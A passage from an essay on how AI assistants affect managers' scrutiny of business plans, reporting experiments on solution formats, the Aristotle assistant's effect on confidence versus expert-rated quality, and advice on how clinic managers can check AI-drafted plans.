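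| Format of the solution | People who liked it best | Correct solutions wrongly flagged | Inserted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Plan first, then steps | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then steps | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Most common of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |

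The third column shows how often people saw an error in a correct solution. The last column doesn't directly show how often they missed an error entirely, because people who failed to locate an error may have known something was wrong but picked the wrong step. With the plan-first format, they failed to locate 42.9% of the errors, so they may have missed up to that share entirely.

The most popular format was worse than plain steps on both measures. Each format received at most 50 judgments, divided between correct and faulty solutions, so the gap in wrongly flagged solutions may reflect only about three people's judgments. The gap in locating errors is too large for so few people to explain. A manager may therefore like a neatly structured plan but find it harder to check. Real plans could be even harder to check, because a wrong explanation for the waits affects the whole plan rather than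 a single step.

In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) tested how an assistant's design affects managers' judgment of their own plans. They recruited 976 managers online in December 2024. Each wrote a plan for a company that would halve restaurant food waste within five years, then revised it. The researchers randomly assigned the managers to revise alone, with GPT-4o in an ordinary chat window, or with a system called Aristotle. Aristotle also used GPT-4o, but sent each request either to an assistant that proposed theories of why a business would succeed or to one that coached the manager. Two experts scored every plan before and after revision.

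The table shows how much more each measure rose with an assistant than without one.

| Measure | GPT-4o chat | Aristotle |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's estimate of the chance of success | +1.7 points | +3.3 points |
| Manager's confidence, from 1 to 7 | +0.21 | +0.23 |
| Experts' score for quality, from 1 to 5 | +0.26 | −0.03 |
| Experts' estimate of the chance of success | +6.2 points | −0.9 points |

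The managers who used Aristotle became more optimistic, but the experts' ratings of their plans did not improve on average, and the small falls could be due to chance. With the ordinary chat, both the managers' confidence and the experts' ratings rose. A specialised assistant is therefore not necessarily better for scrutinising plans than a general one. Writing a plan before using the assistant is sensible, but every manager did this and confidence still rose.

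The results differed between groups. Among 184 managers with at least ten years' experience, Aristotle raised the experts' quality score by 0.42. According to the abstract, these managers improved without becoming more confident, but in the detailed results their confidence rose by 0.39. Among 113 managers with doctorates, Aristotle raised their own estimate of success by 8.4 points with no clear gain in quality. In this group, 64% of those who used Aristotle asked only one question, compared with 34% of those who used the ordinary chat. These groups are small and the researchers compared many outcomes, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

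The experiment is also only a partial test of structured assistance. Nobody carried out the plans, and the model is now old. The version of Aristotle in the experiment left out the parts that help define the problem and test assumptions, which are closest to the procedure described here.

An earlier trial gave half of 640 small business owners in Kenya an adviser based on GPT-4. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, concludes that AI makes human judgment matter more when a problem is broad and fuzzy. If so, the clinics should choose the person who approves the plan as carefully as they choose the assistant.

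That person should receive one page with the aim, the rejected alternatives, the main assumption, the result of its test and the limits at which the plan would be stopped. The forecasts can stay hidden until the manager has written some of their own. The manager should also read the cancellation records rather than rely on the assistant's summary, and say what result would change their mind. A manager who has to do all this can't approve the plan just by clicking "yes", though none of the experiments above tested this arrangement.

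The clinics could also measure both kinds of mistake in their own approvals. They could occasionally give managers practice plans, some containing a known false claim, such as that six nurses had agreed to evening shifts when only two had, and others whose facts someone had checked. They could then record how often managers approved a false claim and how often they objected to a true one. This would show how carefully managers check facts, but not whether they can recognise a wrong explanation for the waits, because the clinics haven't yet established the right one.
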